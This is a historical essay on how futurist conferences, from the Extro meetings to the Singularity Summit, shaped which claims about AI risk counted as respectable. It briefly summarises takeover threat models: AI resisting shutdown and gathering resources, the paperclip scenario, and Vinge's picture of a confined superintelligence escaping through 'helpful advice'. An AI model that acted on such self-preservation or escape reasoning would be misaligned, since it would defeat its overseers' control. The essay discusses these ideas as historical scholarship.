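# How Futurist Conferences Sorted AI Risk Claims into Respectable and Fringe

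## What the conferences were and which claims were at stake

Futurist conferences are meetings about long-range technological change, attended by both researchers and non-researchers. In the 2000s and early 2010s, much of the public discussion of danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) took place at these conferences, where the speakers included scientists, philosophers, investors, novelists and enthusiasts. Some of the claims made there became acceptable for professors to study openly, while others were still seen as science fiction.

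In *Our Final Century* (2003), a book on threats to civilisation, the British astronomer Martin Rees placed the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Both men had predicted a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and the future becomes hard to foresee. Rees also compared belief in the singularity to the Christian expectation of the Rapture. Yet in 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which took AI as one of its main subjects. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

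His co-founders were the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, traced the project to a taxi ride on which Tallinn said he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew the argument that machines might improve themselves beyond human control, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business". Tallinn's standing, then, impressed Price in a way that the argument alone had not, although Price added that he had yet to see a strong case for that degree of pessimism. When the University of Cambridge announced the centre, Price hoped that it would give such risks the "academic respectability that they deserve". He called it "an additional danger" if sociological reasons kept them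 out of serious investigation. Press coverage was less solemn, with The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) describing a plan to study robots taking over the world, "Terminator style".

Rees came to think that the risk of a machine with alien goals deserved a research centre, but his opinion of Kurzweil hardly changed. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) warned that a very powerful computer might have goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes", and he wanted scientists to work out which alleged risks were "pure science fiction". In the same lecture he called Kurzweil the singularity's "leading evangelist" and made fun of his plan to have his body frozen. A year later, in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) described the remaining disagreement about AI as one over "the rate of travel, not the direction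 of travel". In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2019) wrote about AI mostly in terms of lost jobs, unexplained decisions by algorithms and cybercrime, and was still ironic about Kurzweil. More recently, on the podcast Keen On America, he ranked engineered pathogens and the collapse of networks as the most dangerous technological threats of the near future.

### The main meetings

The table covers the best-known meetings from the 1990s to 2017. Several fit the definition of a futurist conference only loosely. The 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society of AI researchers, had no lay audience, but its members judged many of the same claims. A dash means no figure is given.

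| Date | Meeting | Organiser | Place | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Foresight nanotechnology conferences | Foresight Institute | Mostly Silicon Valley | Hundreds | Open |
| March 1993 | VISION-21 symposium | NASA Lewis Research Center and Ohio Aerospace Institute | Ohio | – | Professional meeting, published papers |
| 1994–2001 | Extro conferences | Extropy Institute | California | Up to a few hundred | Open |
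| 2006–2012 | Singularity Summit | Singularity Institute | San Francisco Bay Area and New York | Hundreds or more | Open to public and press |
| July 2008 | Global Catastrophic Risks conference | Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | – | Open by registration |
| February 2009 | Panel on long-term AI futures | AAAI | Asilomar, California | About two dozen | Closed, published summary |
| January 2011 and December 2012 | Winter Intelligence conferences | Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | – | Open by registration |
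| January 2015 | The Future of AI | Future of Life Institute | San Juan, Puerto Rico | Under 100 | Invitation only |
| January 2017 | Beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute | Asilomar, California | Over 100 | Invitation only |

The same people and institutions recur across the conferences. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000, chose the Summit's programmes and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rees's Cambridge centre, CSER, helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting, according to its *About us* page, and an open letter with thousands of signatures followed. Unlike the Summit, which sold tickets, the Puerto Rico meeting was by invitation.

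### Six claims

The conferences covered at least six separate claims, and each needs different evidence. Speakers and reporters often treated them as a single idea to accept or reject, called "AI risk" or "the singularity."

1. A singularity will come by a date that people can forecast. Vinge (1993), in *The Singularity*, extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil later settled on 2045. Vinge conceded that AI enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for thirty years.

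2. An intelligence explosion is possible. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument needs no date and no hostile machine.

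3. Goal-directed machines will tend to resist shutdown and gather resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave this claim its standard form in 2008, arguing that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Price used a popular version in November 2012, when he and his co-founders announced their plan for the Cambridge centre. He told reporters, in Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), that the threat begins when computers direct resources towards their own goals at the expense of human concerns.

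4. A superhuman system with the wrong goals could end humanity. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, finds an early form in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared the "dominance of the machine". Vinge named physical extinction outright in 1993. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied the usual illustration, a superintelligent system that has orders to make paperclips and turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory.

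5. Nearer harms such as job loss, weapons and criminal misuse deserve study. Fear for jobs is older than computing, so this claim has no single origin. Within the futurist literature, Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher level jobs and read "true technological unemployment" as a symptom of the approaching singularity. Someone who thinks superhuman machines impossible can accept the claim without strain.

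6. Governments should restrict advanced AI. Vinge raised this idea in order to reject it. Every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage, he argued, that a law against thinking machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the other side in a 2000 essay that urged people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, robotics among them.

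A person can hold some of these claims and deny others. An intelligence explosion might be possible but still centuries away, and a machine could become superhuman slowly, without an explosion, and still do great damage. Vinge believed in the danger but thought restriction was useless. He also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to their escape.

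People at the conferences knew that the claims were distinct. According to Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute, used to challenge Kurzweil from the audience at futurist meetings. He asked whether the singularity would be good or bad and what anyone could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky complained elsewhere that Kurzweil was promoting a continuation of the last century's progress and calling it the singularity. Yudkowsky found the event frightening and thought it called for intervention, so he considered a forecast of its date beside the point. An outsider who heard both men at one event could easily have missed the disagreement.

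### Respectable claims and true claims

A respectable claim is one that a researcher can discuss or work on without losing professional standing, even if the claim is false. In a paper in *Advances in Computers*, an academic series, Good judged it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Price worried about the opposite case, in which scholars avoid a real danger because it sounds silly. Rees addressed this case in his 2014 lecture with the maxim "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable."

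*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, by the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), defines boundary-work as scientists' practice of crediting science with selected characteristics to mark other intellectual activities as non-science. One of his cases is phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. The city's anatomists complained that phrenological theories were too vague to test and that phrenologists had religious ambitions. They also objected to letting lay audiences judge the theories. George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, told his audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves. The philosopher William Hamilton answered by asking for a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology.

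Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Yet physiological psychologists adopted some ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, without accepting Combe as one of their own. Rejecting Combe therefore did not mean rejecting everything he claimed. The comparison with futurist conferences is imperfect, since many of their speakers held university posts, but Hamilton's objection that an audience of ticket-holders is poorly placed to check a technical claim still applies. Experts' verdicts can't be judged against a fixed standard either. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) examined disputes from phrenology to cold fusion and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from the rest.

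Boundary-work can happen in a lecture hall or a journal, but a conference adds features that the management scholars Lampel and Meyer (2008) described in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*. They proposed the idea of a field-configuring event, a temporary gathering that shapes how a profession, technology or market develops. Such an event brings people of different backgrounds to one place for a few hours or days. It mixes ceremony with unplanned conversation and lets participants trade information and agree on what it means. They leave with contacts and reputation that they can use elsewhere. This last benefit matters most for AI risk, because a scientist who shares a stage with an unknown theorist lends him credibility that he can use with a funder or a university.

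Lampel and Meyer take their example of a technical dispute from Raghu Garud's fieldwork on cochlear implants, devices that restore some hearing. Supporters of single-electrode and multiple-electrode implants clashed at two professional meetings in the 1980s, and the dispute ended only at a "consensus" conference under the US National Institutes of Health. Unlike that conference, the Singularity Summit had no authority to set a standard, and nothing said there bound AI researchers. Lampel and Meyer expect an event with such a weak mandate to work mainly as a networking hub, through the circles and projects that people form around it. Even events attended by governments can change little. The study *On Melting Summits* traces why a long series of United Nations climate conferences failed to produce meaningful solutions.

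### What the records can prove

A printed programme is firm evidence of whom the organisers billed, on what subject and next to whom. Lampel and Meyer recommend that researchers use programmes, attendee lists and sponsors' names, which together identify the people and problems that a field treats as important. But a programme doesn't show who declined to come or how a talk was received, and a sponsor's name on the cover is weak evidence of endorsement. NASA paid for the symposium at which Vinge announced the end of the human era, but that doesn't mean anyone at NASA agreed with him. The claim also had a second venue that winter, when *Whole Earth Review*, a counterculture magazine, published a slightly changed version of his paper.

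Attendees' accounts describe what the events were like, but they also include the writers' assumptions. In The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, a reporter at a two-day singularity conference in a Hyatt hotel reported both Kurzweil's hope of conquering mortality and the possibility that it could "all go badly". The article is useful evidence of what newspaper readers learned, but much weaker evidence of what the other attendees believed. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, described a talk that Vinge gave in 1995 to a local society of computing professionals, who listened "no doubt with some skepticism". The words "no doubt" show that Broderick was guessing at the audience's reaction.

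Later recollections have a further weakness, because the person remembering knows how things turned out. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a former research director at Britain's AI safety institute recalls that researchers adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make worries about extinction more legitimate by grouping them with problems such as self-driving car crashes. The writer was close to events and presents this as a personal view. The account is good evidence that insiders cared about respectability, but weak evidence of why hundreds of other people chose the term.

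Citations are hard to interpret, even though they look more objective. A citation shows that a later author knew of a work, or wanted to appear to, and was willing to name it in public. Authors also cite work they mean to attack, and they sometimes cite carelessly. For example, the University of Cambridge's announcement placed Good's paper in *New Scientist*, while the library record for a reprint of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* gives volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. A missing citation is even harder to interpret, because the author may never have heard of the earlier work, may have found it embarrassing, or may have reached the same idea independently.

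Even when a paper clearly grew out of a conference talk, the idea may have started elsewhere. Good explained in a note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, that he had based his paper on talks at a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles in 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in 1963. The intelligence explosion had therefore been presented to a professional audience more than forty years before the first Singularity Summit opened.

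## Earlier transhumanist and nanotechnology meetings, 1994–2004

A series of earlier meetings, mostly in California, was a closer precedent for the Singularity Summit than Good's talks were. These meetings covered AI alongside life extension, electronic privacy and the freezing of the dead. Many of the organisers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing.

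### The Extro conferences

Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and it held five Extro conferences between 1994 and 2001. In *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94*, Whitaker (1994) invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to his house on the eve of the first conference, which was held in Sunnyvale. Cypherpunks were campaigners for strong encryption. To advertise the third conference, More (1997) promised "a couple of hundred other people who don't think your ideas are crazy". Unusual claims got a friendly hearing at Extro because the audience had come for them, so an outsider could infer very little from applause there.

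AI was prominent from the start. According to the Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, the first keynote speaker was Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the second was Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky also joined the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle on a 1997 panel called "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?", which More had advertised as a discussion of how fast AI would develop. That topic covers when a singularity might occur and whether an intelligence explosion is possible, but not whether either would be dangerous.

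By 2001 a panel title, "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", alluded to the danger. Yudkowsky sat on that panel, and his Singularity Institute, less than a year old, was among the conference's sponsors. "Friendly AI" was his term for advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for people. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates version 1.0 of his long paper *Creating Friendly AI* to 15 June 2001, the day the conference opened. A year earlier he had rushed out another paper in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology group. The conferences seem to have given him an audience and also deadlines for finishing his papers.

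The organisers of the 2001 Extro-5 conference also distinguished acceptable concerns about technology from unacceptable ones. In a press release reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Extro-5 Conference Coming in June* (2001), they listed "Machine Super-Intelligence — Threat or Opportunity?" as a theme and promised that experts would "separate the real concerns from those rooted in lack of knowledge". They named Bill Joy and Prince Charles among the opponents of progress. The Extropy Institute conceded that AI had dangers, but described the conference as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against people who wanted restraints on research. A speaker at Extro could therefore treat unfriendly superintelligence as a design problem and stay in good standing, but one who called for governments to restrict the technology would be seen as an opponent.

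Extro had less success attracting outside academics. More's 1997 announcement listed several scientists and the philosopher Paul Churchland as unconfirmed speakers, and none of them appears in the institute's record of the talks. This is only weak evidence that the name "Extropy" put people off, because speakers drop out for many reasons and the record has at least one error, listing the same panel under both 1999 and 2001.

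### An academically respectable transhumanism

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, wrote that they wanted a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism", free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. He was describing his own motives seven years later, but the passage shows that respectability was an explicit goal.

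The association began by writing a short declaration of principles and a longer list of questions and answers. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the list. The association welcomed members of any political persuasion, whereas the Extropy Institute had started out clearly libertarian. The association's founders kept their ties with the older group. Bostrom reported on the association's work at Extro in 1999, and he later praised the Extropy Institute's mailing list, which he thought had probably mattered more than its conferences. He wrote that online discussions of this kind were, at their best, far ahead of anything in print.

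The association's annual conference was called TransVision. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, sponsored it in 2004 and again in 2005, when it met in Caracas. The institute therefore publicly backed both branches of the movement before it had its own conference. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which let him issue invitations under a university's name.

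### Bill Joy and the hotel bar

The best-known warning of the period, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), came out of a chance meeting at a technology conference. In the autumn of 1998 Joy spoke at Telecosm, an event run by the writer George Gilder. He recalled in the essay that he was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over. Searle and Kurzweil had just appeared on a panel that Joy had missed, and they resumed their argument in front of him. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious.

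Joy had heard such talk before and thought it was science fiction. This time it unsettled him because it came "from someone I respected", much as Tallinn's standing later impressed Price. An unplanned conversation of the kind Lampel and Meyer describe changed his mind, and the formal programme played no part.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage described a society that hands over so many decisions to machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. The reader learned only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy began showing the passage to friends and watching how they reacted when they found out who had written it. He doesn't report their reactions, but he thought Kaczynski's crimes did not invalidate the argument.

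In the essay, Joy grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves. He argued that a self-replicating machine or organism can multiply out of control, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also argued that a small group could make such a machine or organism without rare materials or large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that verification would be harder for technologies with so many commercial uses.

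Joy gave little support for his claims about AI. He expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030, thought that would be enough for intelligent robots, and called a self-copying robot species "only a small step" further. In the same essay, he described software as fragile and said he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. He relied heavily on Kurzweil and Moravec, and gave no reason why faster hardware would overcome the limits of software. He also wanted a different kind of meeting, with participants "not predisposed to fear or favor technology for its own sake". He had raised the subject twice at Aspen Institute events, and he proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside the Pugwash conferences on arms control.

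### The Stanford symposium of April 2000

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought Joy together with Kurzweil and Moravec, whose work Joy had been reading, at a free public symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Its sponsors included Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy. Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, gave the main talks. Merkle joined the panel with the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the radio astronomer Frank Drake and the computer scientist John Koza. Three of the speakers at this Stanford-sponsored event, Moravec, Merkle and Kelly, had also spoken at Extro.

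The announcement, which Leitl (2000) forwarded to a mailing list, described Kurzweil's and Moravec's books as "not the works of crackpots", citing reviews in leading newspapers and magazines that were often favourable. According to an attendee's report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Hofstadter told the audience that he had deliberately chosen guests open to something like sentience in machines. This choice excluded Searle's objection from the debate, so the speakers could argue about pace and danger.

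Joy made most of the argument about danger. According to the same report, he told a crowd of 700 to 800 that machines might gain vast processing power but have no values to guide their actions. This is close to the claim that a superhuman system with the wrong goals could end humanity, although he combined it with a warning about swarms of tiny replicators. Merkle answered that if the audience's side did not build the technology, someone with a worse view of the world would. Kurzweil read out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software, and the audience laughed. Half an hour later Kurzweil conceded that some caution was probably wise. The attendee who wrote the report mentions liking Joy, which may colour the description of him sitting hurt amid the laughter, but also admits to having laughed.

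A transcript published under the symposium's title records Moravec's reply. He attributed the apprehension largely to fear of change. He said that dynamite had spread everywhere and society had developed defences against it, as bodies develop immune systems. An engineered disease might do considerable damage if someone released it, he said, but far more people would then work on stopping it than had worked on making it. He rated the chance of halting the technologies as "essentially zero" because every small improvement gives one company an edge over another. He then discussed robot vacuum cleaners, which he planned to have before 2010. Most of his reply addressed Joy's worry about terrorists with viruses. Moravec said little about the danger from robots themselves, although Joy read Moravec's own book as expecting them to replace humanity.

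Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years, but Merkle was one of Foresight's own people. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, Raj Reddy, founder of the Robotics Institute where Moravec worked, predicted that none of the forecasts by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities. His guess about spending has held up poorly. Hofstadter told the attendee that he had heard nothing new that day, but he stayed interested, and *Is the singularity near?* (2006) records that he spoke at the first Singularity Summit six years later.

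### Drexler, the chemists and the federal money

Nanotechnology went through a similar contest earlier, with far more money at stake. In 1986 Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. It also warned that self-copying machines might consume the living world, an accident soon known as "gray goo". That same year he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology. Joy spoke at its first research conference in October 1989 and told the audience that scientists could not ignore the ethics of their work. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, and he dropped the subject for about a decade.

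Drexler also did technical work, setting out the engineering in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian Patrick McCray groups him with the physicist and space-colony advocate Gerard O'Neill as a "visioneer", someone who combines engineering studies with promoting a grand future.

*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) reconstructs what happened next from 16 interviews, 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 items in the journal *Science*, congressional hearings and news stories. Futurists and science fiction writers first popularized the word "nanotechnology". Scientists then redefined it as any work on structures between 1 and 100 billionths of a metre across. Under that definition, many chemists and physicists were already doing nanotechnology without needing an assembler. The US government used the scientists' definition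 when it launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and the futurists lost their place in the field.

Some of Drexler's supporters thought this was a kind of bait and switch. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that lawmakers believed they were paying for molecular manufacturing as Drexler described it, while the industry actually planned to make products such as stain-resistant trousers. The magazine sided with Drexler and was guessing at what lawmakers believed.

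Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. Smalley had argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to work among individual atoms and too sticky to let go of them. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them on 1 December 2003. Drexler replied that enzymes already assemble molecules precisely without such fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of the materials Drexler had promised. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, describe the exchange as boundary-work by both men and the trade press. In their account, the press reduced many uncertainties to two opposed camps because controversy draws readers.

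The exchange took place three years after the initiative began, so it cannot explain why the money went elsewhere in the first place, but it did make the exclusion public.

### Popularising before convincing specialists

People who worked on AI risk concluded from this history that they should convince the relevant specialists before seeking public support. Luke Muehlhauser stated this lesson most carefully in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was considering how to build up research on AI risk. He had run the Singularity Institute and its successor from 2011 to 2015, and he chose his cases partly because they resembled that young field.

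Muehlhauser paired Drexler's nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Advocates of both sought wide publicity before they had done much science, and they spoke dismissively of the nearest established fields. Chemists and cryobiologists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. They then shut the newcomers out. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists changed their societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" that any of this had slowed either field, and he allowed that doubts about whether the technologies could work at all might explain everything.

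That rival explanation is hard to rule out. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) examined Drexler's proposal almost thirty years after his first book and found little consensus on whether it was feasible. If assemblers are impossible or very remote, funders would have preferred ordinary chemistry however politely Drexler had behaved. The timing also fits the lesson only loosely. *Nanosystems* came out eight years before the federal initiative, so chemists had plenty of time to read it. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, yet the technical case won him no share of the programme. The lesson's defenders can reply that his reputation was already fixed by 1992.

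Early publicity also helped nanotechnology, although it hurt Drexler, who had popularised the subject first. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that the futurists' stories made the public and the government receptive to the idea, which scientists then used to win support. But the word the scientists had borrowed also carried fears, which left their field open to outside interference. Joy's essay revived the gray goo scenario in the same year that the initiative began. Chemists who wanted public money therefore had a practical reason to keep away from Drexler, apart from any irritation at his fame.

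Muehlhauser's study includes a counterexample, Friedrich Hayek, whose *The Road to Serfdom* reached a mass readership through *Reader's Digest* in 1945, two years before he founded the Mont Pèlerin Society to develop free-market ideas. His movement went on to win over many academics and several governments. But Hayek was already an established economist, while Drexler had no such standing among chemists when he published *Engines of Creation*. Hayek's ideas also appealed to wealthy businesses that could pay to spread them.

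## How the Singularity Summit chose its speakers and hosts

The Singularity Institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, founded the Singularity Summit in 2006, according to *Singularity Summit*, the archive the Institute kept under its later name, MIRI. Thiel met the Institute through the nanotechnology circle. Abate (2007) reported in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* that Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute invited him to a dinner with Yudkowsky, and that he soon began giving money. The first programme also drew on people who already knew each other. Seven of its eleven main speakers had organised or addressed the Extro and Foresight meetings or the Stanford symposium of 2000: Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Drexler, Peterson, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

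### Stanford as host

The first Summit took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. Yudkowsky (2006) sent the press release to a transhumanist mailing list under the title *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The release named Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, an undergraduate and master's programme on people and computers, as host. The six co-sponsors were the Singularity Institute, Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a design studio, a biotechnology company and a student transhumanist group.

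Entry was free. An events listing by michaelroyames (2006) gave the capacity as about 1,800. Two days before the event, Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006) reported that the event was full and had a waiting list. Abate later put attendance at 1,300.

*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, called the Institute "the principal driving force behind the event". Tyler Emerson, executive director of the Institute (SIAI), emailed the blogger to say this was only "partially accurate", because "this isn't an SIAI event -- it's a Stanford event". Emerson evidently wanted Stanford to get the credit for the conference, but in the same email he asked the blogger to mention that Yudkowsky's work had helped to win over Thiel, the Institute's donor.

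The blogger's wording was fair. Emerson was a press contact for the event and moderated it with Thiel, and one of his research fellows was speaking. By August 2007, when the Institute was openly the organiser, he was telling the press "I have created the summit" (Emerson, 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*). MIRI's archive lists Stanford as the venue of the first Summit but not as one of its founders.

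Emerson had written in the comments under the blog post that the Institute had to build up knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness and "legitimacy" before it could hire and fund gifted researchers. Stanford's name immediately gave it some of that legitimacy. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduced a newspaper preview that said experts in AI and brain research would "gather at Stanford University" and described the Institute as a nonprofit "co-sponsoring the event". A reader who had never heard of the Institute would have taken the Summit for a university event.

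However, the university had not endorsed any of the claims. Todd Davies, the programme's associate director, said in the press release that some people worked to hasten the singularity, while others thought it unlikely, "or even dangerous and undesirable". Stanford hosted only one of the seven Summits, but the connection remained useful afterwards. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) still described the series as founded to be "the first academic symposium" on the subject, although Hofstadter had held one on the same campus in 2000.

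The 2006 press release also paired nine speakers with questions, most of which assumed the singularity would happen. Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit, and Peterson's was how to bring people and the biosphere through it safely. Only Hofstadter's was about how likely machines were to eclipse people. Bostrom's was whether superintelligence would help to reduce existential risks, such as the use of nanotechnology in war. That wording presents AI as a possible remedy, though the title of his talk in the archive, "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks", could also refer to AI as the danger.

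### Tickets, donors and places on stage

The Institute moved the 2007 Summit to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, extended it to two days and charged $50. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's study of the Institute's tax filings, gives the cost as $101,577. The theatre had 962 seats, so selling every seat at full price would have brought in $48,100, less than half the cost. Thiel gave the Institute $125,000 the same year.

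Estimates of the audience differ. *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007) gives a figure of about 1,000 people, with more than 40 media outlets. Omohundro was a speaker and a member of the Institute's advisory board. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report on the event for the magazine *Reason*, gives a figure of about 600.

In 2008 the organisers tried a smaller theatre in San Jose and capped registration at 500 (Klein, 2008, *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*). Yudkowsky defended the higher charges in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), writing that earlier Summits had been "media successes" but had not raised funds. The Summit met in New York in 2009 and then alternated between there and the San Francisco Bay Area. It first made a surplus in 2010. In February 2011 Karnofsky (2011), co-founder of the charity evaluator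 GiveWell, interviewed the Institute's staff, who called the Summit "(slightly) revenue-positive". They also told him that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the previous year.

Kurzweil and Thiel, who co-founded the Summit with the Institute, were regularly on the programme. Kurzweil was the only person to appear every year, though in 2007 he did so by video link. Thiel introduced the first Summit, was master of ceremonies at the second and gave talks in 2007, 2009 and 2011, mostly on economics. Both men were well known and Kurzweil's book had made the subject popular, so their regular appearances don't prove that money bought them time on stage.

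Yudkowsky's notice for the 2008 summit advertised Marvin Minsky, and KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) listed the robotics pioneer Ruzena Bajcsy first in its line-up. MIRI's archive has no talk by either of them. They may have withdrawn, or the archive may be incomplete, but their names had already helped to promote the event.

### What the titles named

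Talk titles are better evidence of which subjects the Summit advertised than of what speakers argued. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index posted on the Institute's discussion forum, covers 2006 to 2011. It misattributes a talk by Sam Adams of IBM to the ethicist Wendell Wallach and omits two talks from 2010, but MIRI's archive corrects these errors. Together, the two lists give 112 talks, excluding welcomes, panels, debates, interviews and a short follow-up by Kurzweil in 2006.

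For the count, a title qualifies as a danger title if its words name danger from AI, AI safety, friendliness in an AI, or catastrophe in general. Four other groups serve as a comparison:

- Longevity covers ageing, regeneration and the revival of the dying.
- Brains covers any title with "brain", "mind", "consciousness" or a word beginning "neur-".
- Business covers money, jobs and the economy.
- Forecasting covers predictions and the pace of technological change.

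No title falls into two groups, and many, on subjects such as robots or energy, fall into none.

| Year | Talks | Danger | Longevity | Brains | Business | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2007 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2008 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2009 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2010 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 23 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
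| Total | 112 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 7 | 10 |

Fewer than one talk title in twenty mentioned the danger that the Institute existed to prevent. Those that did were the title of Bostrom's 2006 talk; Yudkowsky's "The Challenge of Friendly AI" (2007), "Cognitive biases and giant risks" (2009) and "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence" (2011); and "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." (2010) by the robot designer David Hanson. More than three times as many titles were about brains.

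No title from 2008 qualifies, even though the organisers called that year's Summit "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership". Speakers may still have discussed danger that day. The count excludes an interview with Vinge and a debate between Kurzweil and the science writer John Horgan.

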